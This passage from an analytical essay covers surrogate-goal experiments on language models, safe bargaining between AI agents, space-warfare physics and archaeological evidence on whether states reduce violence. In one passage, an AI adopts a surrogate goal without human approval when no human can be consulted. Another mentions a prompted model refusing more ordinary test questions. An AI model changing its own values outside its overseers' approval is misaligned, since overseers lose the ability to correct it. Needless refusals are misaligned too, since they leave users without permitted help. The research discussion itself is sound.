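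- Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator: the steps are the same, but a specially trained model does the rewriting.

With scaffolding, the model that makes the decision never reads about burned money, so it can't refuse on the grounds that the threat is harmless.

To measure the match, the researchers collected 20 answers to each version of each scenario. For each scenario, they squared the difference between the rate at which the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat and the rate at which the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat. Rates of 70 and 50 per cent, for example, give a squared difference of 0.04. They averaged this over all the scenarios and corrected for chance variation. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

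Fine-tuning produced the closest match, scaffolding was a close second, and prompting did much worse on every model. Fine-tuning and scaffolding also left the responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. The scaffolding result for GPT-3.5 is unreliable because the model often refused to rewrite threats, leaving answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal should affect only how an agent responds to threats. If it also led the agent to campaign against artists who burn banknotes, the agent would waste its owner's resources. The researchers therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. With scaffolding, the models' choices shifted by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The shift was just over 5 points for prompting when the model reasoned in writing first, about 9 for fine-tuning, and more than 10 for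 prompting without written reasoning. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no such effect, and the researchers favour scaffolding overall.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and models from the Claude 3 family, all of which were already old when the paper appeared. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. Newer models may follow the instructions better, but they may also notice more readily that burning money hurts nobody. The researchers also had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour before the test, because some models never gave in to any threat and others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to waste money on pineapple pizzas.

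The scenarios were also simple. The agent could only give in or refuse, and each threat came with a ready-made harmless equivalent. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own advertisements, and it is unclear what the matching response to burned money would be. No one played Alice's role, so although the experiment shows that an agent can treat the two kinds of threat alike, it doesn't show that a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless kind.

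### Would each side agree?

A target can adopt a surrogate goal alone, but a simulated war requires both sides. Both would gain, but either might hesitate because of three risks that the Center on Long-Term Risk identifies. The other side may join but demand more, because failing to agree would now do less damage. It may stay out and demand more from anyone who seems willing to make conflicts less destructive. Or the two sides may want different replacements for war. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a real war, it may insist on a lottery with the same odds, while B insists on a coin toss.

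*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) derives conditions under which each side would choose to take part. In its model, each actor submits a computer program that can read the other's. The programs first compute the outcome of both sides' original strategies. If that outcome is a conflict, they compare the replacement outcomes each side would accept and choose one that both allow. If there is none, or if either program does not renegotiate, the programs follow the original strategies.

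This procedure deals with the first risk because each side makes the same demands whether or not the other takes part, a property called *participation independence*. If B demands 45 in either case, A doesn't weaken its position by agreeing to a simulated war.

Ruling out the second risk requires assuming that A expects a rival who stays out to treat it no worse for being willing to renegotiate. This is plausible, since that willingness doesn't change how A's program behaves towards such a rival, who would gain nothing by punishing A. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a rival may rely on cruder signals and demand more from anyone who uses these schemes at all.

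To avoid a dispute over replacements, each side accepts a set of them. DiGiovanni and his co-authors show that, under their assumptions, each side can safely include enough options to guarantee both a minimum. That minimum is what a side would get from the efficient deal it likes least, where a deal is efficient if nobody can improve it for one side without hurting the other. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, the third is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth nothing. If both insist on their favourite slot, they can fall back on the third, which gives each side its minimum. Together they get 2, which is better than nothing but half of the 4 they could have had.

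The guarantee matters most when war is worse than surrender. If two powers would both rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, it rules out annihilation. It offers much less protection against an ordinary war. When A and B can divide 100 in any way they like, each side's least favourite efficient deal gives it nothing. A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 30, so the guarantee does not rule out war between them.

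The proof also assumes that both sides commit at the same time, know each other's options and payoffs, and can check exactly how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk has unpublished work suggesting that the timing assumption is unnecessary, but it has yet to confirm this. The Center also acknowledges that the published procedure offers a fallback unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The likely solution is to withdraw the offer from anyone who does this, but nobody has formally shown that this works.

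Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem, which is that a safe Pareto improvement is better than the original strategy but may be worse than some third strategy. For instance, Aliceland's government might prefer the new orders to leaving everything to its commission, but still think it would do best by ordering an invasion. DiGiovanni and his co-authors try to avoid this problem by starting from any strategy a side might want to use.

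### How early commitments could rule these schemes out

Some researchers think participation independence is too weak. An AI might satisfy it by demanding 60 per cent whether or not its rival takes part, but have chosen 60 instead of 50 because it expected the rival to take part. A stricter condition, *foreknowledge independence*, requires the AI to make the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the rival would stay out. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled whether this condition is necessary.

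The effect of a surrogate goal depends on whether the agent adopts it before or after its demands are set. An agent that adopts the goal first has something to lose from threats against it, and so has a reason to moderate its demands. If the agent's makers set the demands first, threats against the surrogate goal will never hurt them, so they may demand more. Other actors could then refuse to accept the surrogate goal.

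Developers might also block these schemes by accident. The Center imagines a company that forbids its AI from changing the AI's own values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against a badly aligned AI. But if a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. The company could have allowed an exception for surrogate goals when the AI could not consult a human. AIs caught in a commitment race might also bind themselves to crude demands that rule out a simulated war later.

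The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not consider this nearly certain. It plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and says the models it has tried mostly reason poorly about the subject.

### Limits

A surrogate goal does not stop extortion. Bob's agent still hands over resources worth 30 whenever it gives in, and it gives in as often as before. Baumann accepts this and suggests adding other defences, preferably once the surrogate goal is in place. If Bob then becomes equally firm against both kinds of threat, Alice still has no reason to return to the original kind, and any punishment for his firmness should fall on the surrogate.

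Surrogate goals also don't help against people who want the harm itself, since someone who hates Bob gets no satisfaction from burning money. Ordinary rivals pose a milder version of this problem. If $100 of hostile advertising wins Alice customers worth $40, carrying out the threat costs her a net $60, so she won't burn $100 instead. Bob's agent would have to mind her burning $60 as much as it minds the $100 campaign, so Bob needs to know how much the campaign would earn her. If it would earn her more than $100, she will run it whatever he does.

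Finally, the threatener has to believe that the surrogate goal is real. If Alice thinks it is a trick, she will threaten Bob in the ordinary way. Baumann argues that this leaves Bob no worse off than before, since his agent still cares about the original harm. That is no longer true if Bob has also made the agent less likely to give in to ordinary threats, to steer Alice towards the harmless ones. An agent with a surrogate goal also has a reason to hide it, because anyone who learns of the goal can use it to make threats. The agent may even want a second surrogate goal to protect the first. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the goal before adopting it and then fixing it permanently. AIs that could inspect one another could easily check such an announcement, but the first AIs able to fight a devastating war may not have that ability.

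## Attack and defence between stars and galaxies

Safe ways of bargaining matter less if nobody can gain by attacking. That depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. Suppose an attacker has to spend *k* for every unit the defender spends, and the defender owns resources worth *V*. If the defender spends *D* on defence, an attacker gains only when *kD* is less than *V*, so greedy neighbours will stay away once *D* exceeds *V*/*k*. If *k* is 100, everyone can be secure by spending 1 per cent of what they own. If *k* is 1/4, a defender would need to spend four times what it owns, so it has to rely on treaties, retaliation or striking first.

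Conflict losses in a universe with many owners could therefore be tiny or enormous, depending largely on *k*. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who admits to not being a physicist, tries to work out from known physics which it would be. Millidge imagines a war between two civilisations, one controlling the energy of the Milky Way and the other that of Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. Both have already invented everything useful. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours presented the analysis to a wider audience in 2026.

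### Beams

The fastest weapon is a laser. A civilisation that had surrounded its stars with energy collectors could aim many beams at one point in the other galaxy, with a combined power of perhaps 10³⁵ watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beams would do it in about a millisecond. Wiblin's figure of a few microseconds is too short. The victims would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beams.

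*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of Millidge's essay, objects that laser beams spread out. The radius of the spot is about 1.22*λL*/*D*, where *λ* is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the mirror. With infrared light and a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide, the spot would have a radius of 29 million kilometres, whereas Millidge hoped for a few hundred kilometres. The critique puts the necessary mirror at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres. That seems too large, since the formula gives a mirror of about 10¹¹ metres, two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, for a 300-kilometre spot. The attacker may not need even that, because the Earth would catch enough energy in the wide spot to break it apart in about six hours.

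The best defence is to move. Attackers in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and any beam they fire takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They can predict where a star will be by then, but not a habitat that fires its engines at random. If the habitat's speed changes by 1 metre per second, after 5 million years it could be up to about 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun away from its predicted position.

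That is still not enough, because the attackers could widen the beam to cover everywhere the habitat might be. Spread over that circle, 10³⁵ watts would be about 900 times as bright as sunlight on Earth. But if the habitat's speed varies by 30 metres per second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, the circle's radius grows to half a light year and the beam is no brighter than sunlight.

In Millidge's scenario, defenders therefore take their stars apart and distribute the hydrogen as fuel to billions of habitats on irregular orbits. Attacking these habitats would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog".

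Millidge notes that very large, fast minds need their parts close together, and a civilisation that scatters for safety has to give up some of that speed and depth of thought. It can't wait for signs of trouble before scattering, because it can't detect a beam before the beam arrives. The value it gives up is a loss from conflict even if nobody ever fires. Millidge doesn't estimate this loss, but it could easily exceed the value of the resources spent on weapons if dense minds account for much of the future's value.

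### Projectiles and invasion fleets

A projectile travelling at nearly the speed of light can solve the aiming problem by detecting targets and steering as it approaches. Its speed alone would destroy whatever it hit, without explosives. But the light from its launch arrives first. At a fraction *β* of the speed of light, a projectile launched from *d* light years away gives a defender who sees the launch *d*(1/*β* − 1) years of warning. From Andromeda at 0.9 of the speed of light, that is about 278,000 years, a little more than the 250,000 that Wiblin gives.

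The same formula applies if the defender spots the projectile later, with *d* as its distance at that moment.

| Distance when seen | Warning at 0.9 of light speed | Warning at 0.99 of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 50,000 light years | 5,600 years | 500 years |
| 10 light years | 1.1 years | 37 days |
| 1 light-hour | 7 minutes | 36 seconds |

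The defender can knock the projectile off course and blind its sensors instead of destroying it. Space is so empty that the projectile will then almost certainly hit nothing. The critique doubts that this would take little energy. It estimates that giving a million-tonne projectile a sideways speed of 25 metres per second would take about 10²⁰ joules. That would move it 100 kilometres off course in the 4,000 seconds it needs to cover the last light-hour. But this is only about a millionth of the energy the projectile carries at 0.9 of light speed, which is about 10²⁶ joules.

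The defender has less time than this suggests. If it first sees the projectile one light-hour away, only 400 seconds remain before impact, and about half of those pass before its laser beam reaches the projectile. The push then has to be about 19 times as hard. Even so, the push takes less than a ten-thousandth of the energy that the attacker put into the projectile.

For a single projectile, *k* might be in the tens of thousands. The ratio for a whole war would be lower, because the defender must also spend resources on sensors, shots that miss and lasers that sit idle for millions of years. Attackers can keep projectiles cold and dark, add decoys, or have each projectile split into a swarm near its target. Defenders can post sensors far outside their galaxy and spread dust along likely approaches to damage projectiles and make them glow. Millidge expects the defender to win this contest,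 but is judging technology that nobody has built.

Invasion fleets are the least promising weapon at the start of a war, because the ships have to stop at their target. The attacker can launch them with lasers at home, but they have to carry their own means of braking. A ship slowing down from 90% of the speed of light with a perfect engine, whose exhaust is pure light, must start braking with 4.4 times the mass it will have on arrival. If the exhaust moves at a tenth of the speed of light, the ship must start with about 2.5 million times its arrival mass. The exhaust also points at the defenders while the ship brakes, possibly for thousands of years.

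According to the critique, a magnetic sail could slow a ship without fuel by dragging on the thin gas between galaxies. This removes the mass problem, but the drag gives off radiation too, so the fleet would still be visible. It would then face an enemy with all its industry close by.

A better plan for the attacker would be to slip in a few small self-copying machines to build weapons inside the defender's galaxy. A defender therefore has to watch its whole territory, even during a bombardment. It would also keep hidden weapons for retaliation, which wouldn't stop a first strike but would make it less attractive. The attacker would also have to wait 5 million years to see whether even its first beams had hit anything.

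*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Black holes could supply enough energy for an attack, but most ways of delivering it to a target in another galaxy fail. If this is right, mature civilisations will mostly keep the galaxies they are first to settle. As Wiblin puts it, even an AI that wanted only paperclips would end up with fewer of them if it invaded its neighbours than if it stayed at home. The race to settle would then matter more, because latecomers could take little from those who arrived first.

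### What the advantage depends on

All this assumes evenly matched civilisations that prepared in advance. According to the critique, this comes close to assuming the answer, because real rivals are usually unequal. An attacker with a billion-year head start might control so many galaxies that it could win despite losing far more resources than the defender. A young civilisation clustered around its stars could lose nearly everything to a surprise attack. New physics could also overturn the result. For example, if an attacker could carry one end of a wormhole into the enemy's galaxy, its supply lines would no longer be millions of light years long.

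The calculation also covers only attackers who want to make a net gain. *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, an interview with the futurist, gives the example of a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering. It might want to take resources away from a neighbour that causes some pain, even if the neighbour's people are happy on the whole. Wiblin thinks such a civilisation could often get what it wanted using fewer resources by negotiating.

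But negotiation brings back the problem of threats. Strong defences stop Alice from seizing Bob's galaxy, but she doesn't need to reach it to extort him. She can threaten to mistreat animals in her own galaxy, where her defences protect her from anyone who wants to stop her. An advantage for defence therefore reduces losses from conquest and from arming against it, but does little to reduce the threats that worried MacAskill and Moorhouse.

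Distance matters most. Between neighbouring stars, defenders have weeks or months of warning of projectiles, and attackers can aim beams using information that is only years old. Suppose a rival ten light years away turned the whole output of a star like the Sun into a beam. A habitat would have to vary its speed unpredictably by about 470 metres per second to force the rival to spread the beam until it was no brighter than sunlight, compared with 30 metres per second against a beam from the whole of Andromeda. Millidge still gives defence a small advantage between neighbouring stars.

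Sandberg likewise concludes that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. Someone on Mars can move out of the way during the months a missile takes to arrive. In Earth orbit everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. At the largest scales, the expansion of the universe eventually carries civilisations so far apart that they can't even signal each other.

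### The dispute over Earth orbit

Orbit is the one part of space where states already prepare for war, and many military writers agree with Sandberg that it favours attack. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman cites a 2008 operation in which the United States shot down one of its own satellites. The operation cost between $40 million and $60 million, and the satellite was worth hundreds of millions. Goodman puts the ratio of the two at no more than 1 to 4, which is the *k* of 1/4 in the example above. Jamming is even cheaper: researchers jammed a drone's GPS at close range with a $420 radio, while the 24 satellites that GPS navigation needs would cost about $11.9 billion at current prices.

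*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) adds that defenders in orbit have few places to hide or dig in and no supply base nearby. They would have to defend themselves by counterattacking at once. This gives each side a reason to strike first, though Kleitz thinks deterrence and arms control could still prevent war.

Goodman's ratio compares the cost of an attack with the price of the satellite, but a defender wants to protect the service the satellite provides. Townsend (2018), in *Space*, argues that defence has the advantage once many satellites can do the same job, because a signal can move to another satellite within moments. If an interceptor costs $40 million and each satellite costs $1 million, the attacker spends 40 times as much as the defender loses. Fewer than 2,000 satellites were active when Townsend wrote. Starlink alone now has more than 10,000, according to FPRI's *Nothing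 New Under the Golden Dome* (2026).

Having many satellites doesn't protect everything they do. Townsend accepts that no commercial satellite can replace those that warn of missile attacks, and The Cipher Brief's *America's Intelligence Satellites Are Proliferating. Their Protection Is Not* makes the same point about the largest spy satellites. Losing these satellites would also alarm a nuclear power more than losing any others. Attacks also leave debris that threatens everyone. The Secure World Foundation (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from four countries' anti-satellite tests, 2,773 of them still in orbit.

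The sources disagree partly because some consider individual satellites, which are easy to destroy, and others consider large networks, which are becoming hard to disable. States are arming either way. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary revealed that the country had weapons in orbit but did not say what type (Stassis 2026, *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*). Experts said that China and Russia might respond openly (Novelly 2026, *US military has ‘on-orbit’ space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals*).

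As long as people live on planets, the wider solar system could be as dangerous as orbit. In *Colder wars*, Branwen (2009) imagines a cold war in which rivals can divert asteroids onto each other's worlds. The victims might not see the asteroid in time, might have nothing left to retaliate with, and might not know whom to blame. Deterrence would then fail, and each side would have reason to strike first.

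Any powers that divide the galaxies among themselves will probably start in this solar system, on planets whose orbits anyone can predict. They would have to survive the period when attack is easiest before distance could protect them. The first premise of the case for a single controller is therefore much stronger for that period than for the billions of years afterwards.

### Dangers that spread by themselves

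Distance and dispersal protect much less against something that spreads by itself than against weapons that have to find their targets. The extreme case is vacuum decay. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and if an experiment or weapon pushed a tiny region into a more stable one, the change would spread outward at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming, deflect it or hide from it. Strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact, could also spread, as could machines that copy themselves and attack whatever they find.

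For dangers like these, more actors mean more risk, because a single reckless one can cause a disaster. Suppose 100,000 independent actors each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever starting one. The chance that none does is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. If the 1 in 100,000 is instead each actor's risk per million years, the chance that none starts a disaster in 10 million years is about 1 in 22,000. An actor might even start one on purpose, for instance to end suffering that it thought could not be stopped any other way.

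These figures depend on each actor's individual risk, which nobody knows. If it is 1 in 10 million, the total risk falls to 1 per cent. The calculation also treats the actors' risks as independent, but if the disaster is physically impossible, it is impossible for all of them. With an even chance that the disaster is possible, the total risk falls from 63 per cent to about 32 per cent.

A more stable vacuum could also exist without any technology being able to reach it. Physics allows things that nobody could make. For example, the equations of gravity can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter. Sandberg adds that even vacuum decay would be "only a local problem", since the expansion of the universe would keep it from ever reaching the most distant regions, though only a few remote colonies would be saved this way.

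Self-copying machines are a lesser danger to an advanced civilisation, which could watch for them and destroy them before they built up an industry. It is plausible that superintelligent AIs will exist long before anyone settles another star and could travel with the settlers to prevent reckless experiments, but people would have to arrange this before the first ships leave. A shared rule with monitors to enforce it would be enough, whoever set the colonies' other aims.

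### Torres and the missing Leviathan

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common ruler fight because they compete, fear one another and want a reputation for strength. His remedy was Leviathan, a state strong enough to keep everyone at peace. *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (Torres, 2018) concludes that settling the universe could make human extinction more likely. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) reconstructs the argument from a longer article by Torres. The argument is that peace in space requires some kind of Leviathan and nobody can create one, so settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war.

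Torres gives several reasons for thinking that a Leviathan is impossible. Isolated colonies would evolve into different species with different emotions and ways of thinking. The distances would be too great for shared institutions. Future weapons might be so destructive that deterrence would fail. Trade and democracy help keep the peace on Earth, but colonies might have neither.

Philosophical Disquisitions replies that isolation could just as well prevent war. Colonies that don't share resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about, and no obvious reason to care what happens 200 light years away. This argument holds for colonists with modest aims, but not for those who want as many resources as possible or object on principle to how others live.

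The published reply, Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, disputes the physics. It argues that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years or longer and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to the mass of more than 3,000 Suns converted entirely into energy. It also argues, in agreement with Millidge, that raiders would find defended systems far harder to take than the billions of undefended stars elsewhere. But an attacker could kill a galaxy's inhabitants without scattering its stars. At a millisecond per planet, Millidge's beam could destroy a hundred billion planets in about three years, killing any inhabitants who had stayed on them.

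Ćirković also expects future minds to abandon aggression, because it is a product of natural selection. But none of the causes of war in Fearon's model requires aggression, so a superintelligence with no biological past could still decide to attack a rival before the rival grew stronger.

Ćirković's political objection is more convincing. Torres fears colonies because their inhabitants would become so different from one another. But new kinds of minds would also appear on Earth, where they could attack each other far more easily. If such differences inevitably lead to war, someone would have to suppress them on Earth as well. Ćirković finds that conclusion repugnant and notes that much of the objection could also apply to Bostrom's singleton.

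Torres's argument gives little support to a single controller. If the distances between stars are too great for any central authority to keep the peace, a ruler on Earth could not keep it either. Torres recommends delaying space settlement for as long as possible.

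## Whether central authority has reduced violence in history

The third premise of the case for a single controller is that one supreme authority would bring peace. History offers some evidence, because people have lived both with and without rulers strong enough to stop them fighting. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes predicted that life without government would be "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short". His remedy was a sovereign who would keep the peace by punishing offenders. The sovereign could be an assembly or, as Hobbes preferred, a king, but its subjects could never lawfully punish or depose it. This makes the sovereign closer to a single controller than to a modern democracy.

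In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker estimated that violence caused about 15 per cent of deaths in prehistoric societies without states, compared with about 3 per cent in the twentieth century, even counting the world wars, mass killings and man-made famines. He also argued that homicide in Europe fell by a factor of 10 to 50 after kings brought separate feudal lands under central control. Pinker attributed only part of the decline in violence to states, and also credited trade and changes in values. Other researchers dispute both how violent stateless people were and how many people states have killed.

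### Before the first states

Pinker's 15 per cent combines foragers with stateless farmers. Thomson and Halstead, in *Violence Before Agriculture*, looked at foragers separately, since everyone lived by foraging for about 96 per cent of human history. Of 13,732 skeletons from before farming, about 1.9 per cent had signs of a violent death. Many killings leave no mark on bone, so Thomson and Halstead raised the estimate to 3.4 per cent, which they admit took a good deal of guesswork. That is about a quarter of Pinker's figure, or roughly 100 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year compared with more than 400.

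They also left out living groups whose death rates are weak evidence about prehistory. One of Pinker's sources put war deaths among the Ache of Paraguay at 30 per cent of all deaths, but according to the magazine Works in Progress, loggers with guns had inflicted most of the violent deaths that source counted.

The lower figure undermines the idea that humans evolved amid constant war, but it doesn't show that states fail to reduce violence. By the same method, Thomson and Halstead estimated that violence killed 9.2 per cent of early farmers without states, nearly three times the share among foragers. They suggest the share was higher because farmers had stores and fixed homes to defend, while foragers could walk away from a quarrel. If so, distance limited violence without a ruler, and it might do the same between remote colonies in space. The evidence for the earliest periods is very thin,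 though, since only 154 of the skeletons are more than 14,000 years old.

Thomson and Halstead took most of their archaeological data from *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, by Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), who had a different aim. They wanted to estimate how often humans would kill each other if they behaved as their place on the mammal family tree suggests. From records of 1,024 mammal species, they predicted that humans would cause 2 per cent of human deaths. They then compared this with the share in about 600 human populations from the Stone Age to the present.

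Gómez and colleagues found that the rate of killing was close to their prediction in prehistoric bands and tribes, above it in chiefdoms and below it in states. The lower rate in states seems to support Hobbes, but the results by date support him less. Most historical periods were more violent than predicted, and the rate dropped markedly only in the last 500 years. Scientific American's *Was Civilization the Cure for Primordial Human Violence?* stresses that killing rose for thousands of years after people began to form chiefdoms, states and empires. Both results could be true if many people in those periods still lived outside effective states. But the data combine war, murder, infanticide and execution, so they can't show which of these a state reduced.

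### Broken skulls in the Middle East and the Andes

The Middle East had some of the world's first states, and its cemeteries contain skeletons from before and after those states formed. For *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023) collected data on 3,539 skeletons of people aged 15 or over from seven countries. They counted weapon wounds and skull injuries above the line where a hat brim would sit, because accidents usually injure the head lower down. They found such injuries in 323 skeletons, or 9.1 per cent.

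The table gives rough levels of violence relative to the worst period, calculated from their main statistical model. The model adjusts for region and for towns, royal tombs and battle sites.

| Period (BCE) | Skeletons | Violence relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Neolithic and earlier (12,000–4500) | 1,186 | 26% |
| Chalcolithic, or Copper Age (4500–3300) | 581 | 100% |
| Early Bronze Age (3300–2000) | 1,175 | 45% |
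| Middle Bronze Age (2000–1550) | 199 | 16% |
| Late Bronze Age (1550–1200) | 65 | too uncertain to say |
| Iron Age (1200–400) | 333 | 33% |

Baten and colleagues found that violence peaked as people crowded into the first cities and weak early states began to form. It then fell as kingdoms acquired officials, written laws and courts, and as long-distance trade grew. Drought, iron weapons, horses and population size did not explain the fall. This is some of the best archaeological evidence for Hobbes's claim that central authority reduces violence, although the researchers do not claim that states caused the change.

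The sample is weaker than its size suggests. Two-thirds of the skeletons come from Turkey, where violence did not clearly fall between the Copper Age and the Early Bronze Age. Only 12 of the Copper Age skeletons come from Mesopotamia, where some of the strongest early states arose. The true level of violence in the Middle Bronze Age could be from 4 to 66 per cent of the peak. Baten and colleagues describe a later rise in violence, as some states collapsed and others grew into empires, but they have few skeletons from the Late Bronze Age. In the model used for the table, the Iron Age was still less violent than the Early Bronze Age.

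If the trend is real, it is stronger evidence that states reduce violence than that a single ruler does. Violence was lowest in the Middle Bronze Age, after two large empires had broken up and many smaller states were fighting for supremacy. Some of the violence may also have moved to the borders. Injuries were three times as common in Iran as in Mesopotamia, and were concentrated in areas where royal inscriptions describe Mesopotamian kings going to war. Baten and colleagues conclude that these states partly redirected violence towards outsiders.

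States in the Andes protected women more than men. In *Political organization and gender predict violence in the Andean archaeological record* (2024), Snyder and Arkush compiled data on 8,607 adults from before the Spanish conquest. They distinguished healed skull injuries from unhealed ones, which may have been fatal. Women and men had the same odds of a potentially fatal injury in independent communities, but in states the odds were much lower for women and no lower for men. Perhaps states stopped raids on villages, which killed both sexes, but sent men to fight elsewhere.

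The Inca empire may have done more to reduce violence. *Broken Skulls and the State!*, an essay on recent research, describes an earlier study of the same region by Arkush. In some highland areas, more than 30 per cent of skeletons from 1000 to 1450 had injuries, and violence appears to have declined after the Inca conquered their neighbours. But Eisner and Peng's 2026 review of skeletal evidence from around the world, summarised in *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so*, found some of the highest injury rates during civil wars and imperial collapse. Any estimate of the lives a central authority saves should therefore also count the deaths when it breaks down.

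Skulls are a poor measure of some kinds of harm. Poison and most stab wounds leave no trace on them, and a healed fracture may come from a fall. About 18 per cent of people in the modern United States have had a brain injury, mostly from accidents, and many ancient cemeteries show a similar rate of skull injuries. Archaeologists also can't tell from a fractured skull whether the killer was a robber, a soldier or an executioner. A warlike state's cemeteries can look peaceful because soldiers who died abroad may be buried far from home. Counting skull fractures also misses people who starved or who obeyed out of terror.

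### Murder and the law

The criminologist Manuel Eisner's estimates from written records suggest that homicide in Europe fell from 20 or more per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to 1 or 2 in the twentieth century. Kings gained power over the same centuries, but Eisner attributes much of the decline to growing self-control. In *From Swords to Words* (2014), he found that homicide rates tracked measures of how far societies promoted civility, self-discipline and long-term thinking. Central power alone explains the pattern poorly, since homicide fell early in the Dutch Republic, which had a weak central government, and much later in Italy.

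Medieval England shows how much the law can matter under the same ruler. *Broken Skulls and the State!* describes a study of coroners' records in which Eisner and colleagues estimated that fourteenth-century London and York had 20 to 30 homicides per 100,000 people a year. Oxford had 90 to 100, which amounted to five or six killings a year among only about 6,000 inhabitants. The same king ruled all three cities, but about three-quarters of the recorded victims and perpetrators in Oxford were clerics, mostly students, whom the ordinary courts could not prosecute. Church courts usually gave offenders a penance or a fine. Legal immunity probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Oxford also had many young men in rival gangs.

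None of these comparisons proves that authority caused peace. A state may be easier to build where there is already peace, and wealth may help with both. Allen, Anderson and Diao (2026) come closer to a causal test in *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*. They collected records of violence between settlers and more than 200 Native American tribes in 21 western states during the nineteenth century. Settlers rushed to new mines whether or not the area was already violent, so mine discoveries can help isolate the effect of settlers' early arrival. Small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government drove most of the conflict. Violent deaths ceased when state institutions arrived.

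The mines are better evidence of what settlers do without a government than of what a government does when it arrives. By the time officials reached a county, the settlers may have been too numerous to resist, or the tribes may already have lost their land. Peace after a conquest is a reduction in violence, but it doesn't show that the authority was fair or that the losers were better off. Governments also weren't neutral. California's, for example, paid for militia expeditions against Native Americans in the 1850s.

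### Killing by governments

A state that can stop its subjects from killing one another can also kill them. The political scientist R. J. Rummel called a government's murder of people under its control "democide" and counted it separately from deaths in battle. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments had murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, roughly four times as many as died in battle. He later raised the total for the century to 262 million, partly by adding 38 million deaths in the Chinese famine of 1958–62, which he had first left out because he thought the famine was unintended.

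Many historians consider Rummel's figures much too high. He combined published estimates of very uneven quality, many from before the Soviet archives opened. He attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin's government. The historian Timothy Snyder, who could use archival research, estimated that it deliberately killed about 6 million civilians, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. Tomislav Dulić examined Rummel's figures for Tito's Yugoslavia and found that they too relied on poor sources.

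How the twentieth century compares with prehistory can depend on which death toll is used. Pinker used a figure of about 180 million deaths from war, mass killing and man-made famine. With an average world population of about 3 billion, that is 60 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Rummel's higher total, plus nearly 40 million battle deaths, would raise the rate to about 100, the same as Thomson and Halstead's estimate for foragers. Thomson and Halstead add that modern medicine saves many people who would once have died of their wounds, so fewer deaths need not mean fewer attacks. But even with Rummel's total, the twentieth-century rate is far below the 277 that Thomson and Halstead estimate for early farmers without states.

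The political scientist Barbara Harff found that almost all genocides and political mass murders between 1955 and the late 1990s began during or soon after a civil war, revolution or collapse of government. A defender of single control could argue from this that if governments kill mainly because they fear losing power, a controller whom nobody could challenge might be less dangerous. But Harff also found that autocracies in such crises were more than three times as likely as democracies to commit mass murder, so the lack of limits on a government matters too.

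The Chinese famine is a harder case for defenders of central authority, because Mao's policy killed tens of millions of people in a country largely at peace, where his government had no serious rival for power. Officials exaggerated harvests to please their superiors, the state took grain that the villages needed, and people who reported the truth risked punishment. Elections offer only partial protection, because they do little for people who cannot vote. Several governments that killed large numbers of people in their colonies were democracies at home.

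### Whether large wars have declined

Hobbes knew that giving each country a sovereign left the sovereigns with no ruler above them. He compared them to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but thought this harmed their subjects much less than having no government would. The wars of the twentieth century made that hard to believe. Since 1945, however, the great powers have largely avoided fighting each other directly, and Pinker sees this "long peace" as part of a real decline in war.

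Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog, which begins in 1400, shows no steady long-term trend in the rate of deaths from conflict. The rate swings between about 1 and nearly 200 per 100,000 people a year. It fell from about 20 in 1950 to 2 in 2000, but earlier centuries also had quiet periods that ended in terrible wars.

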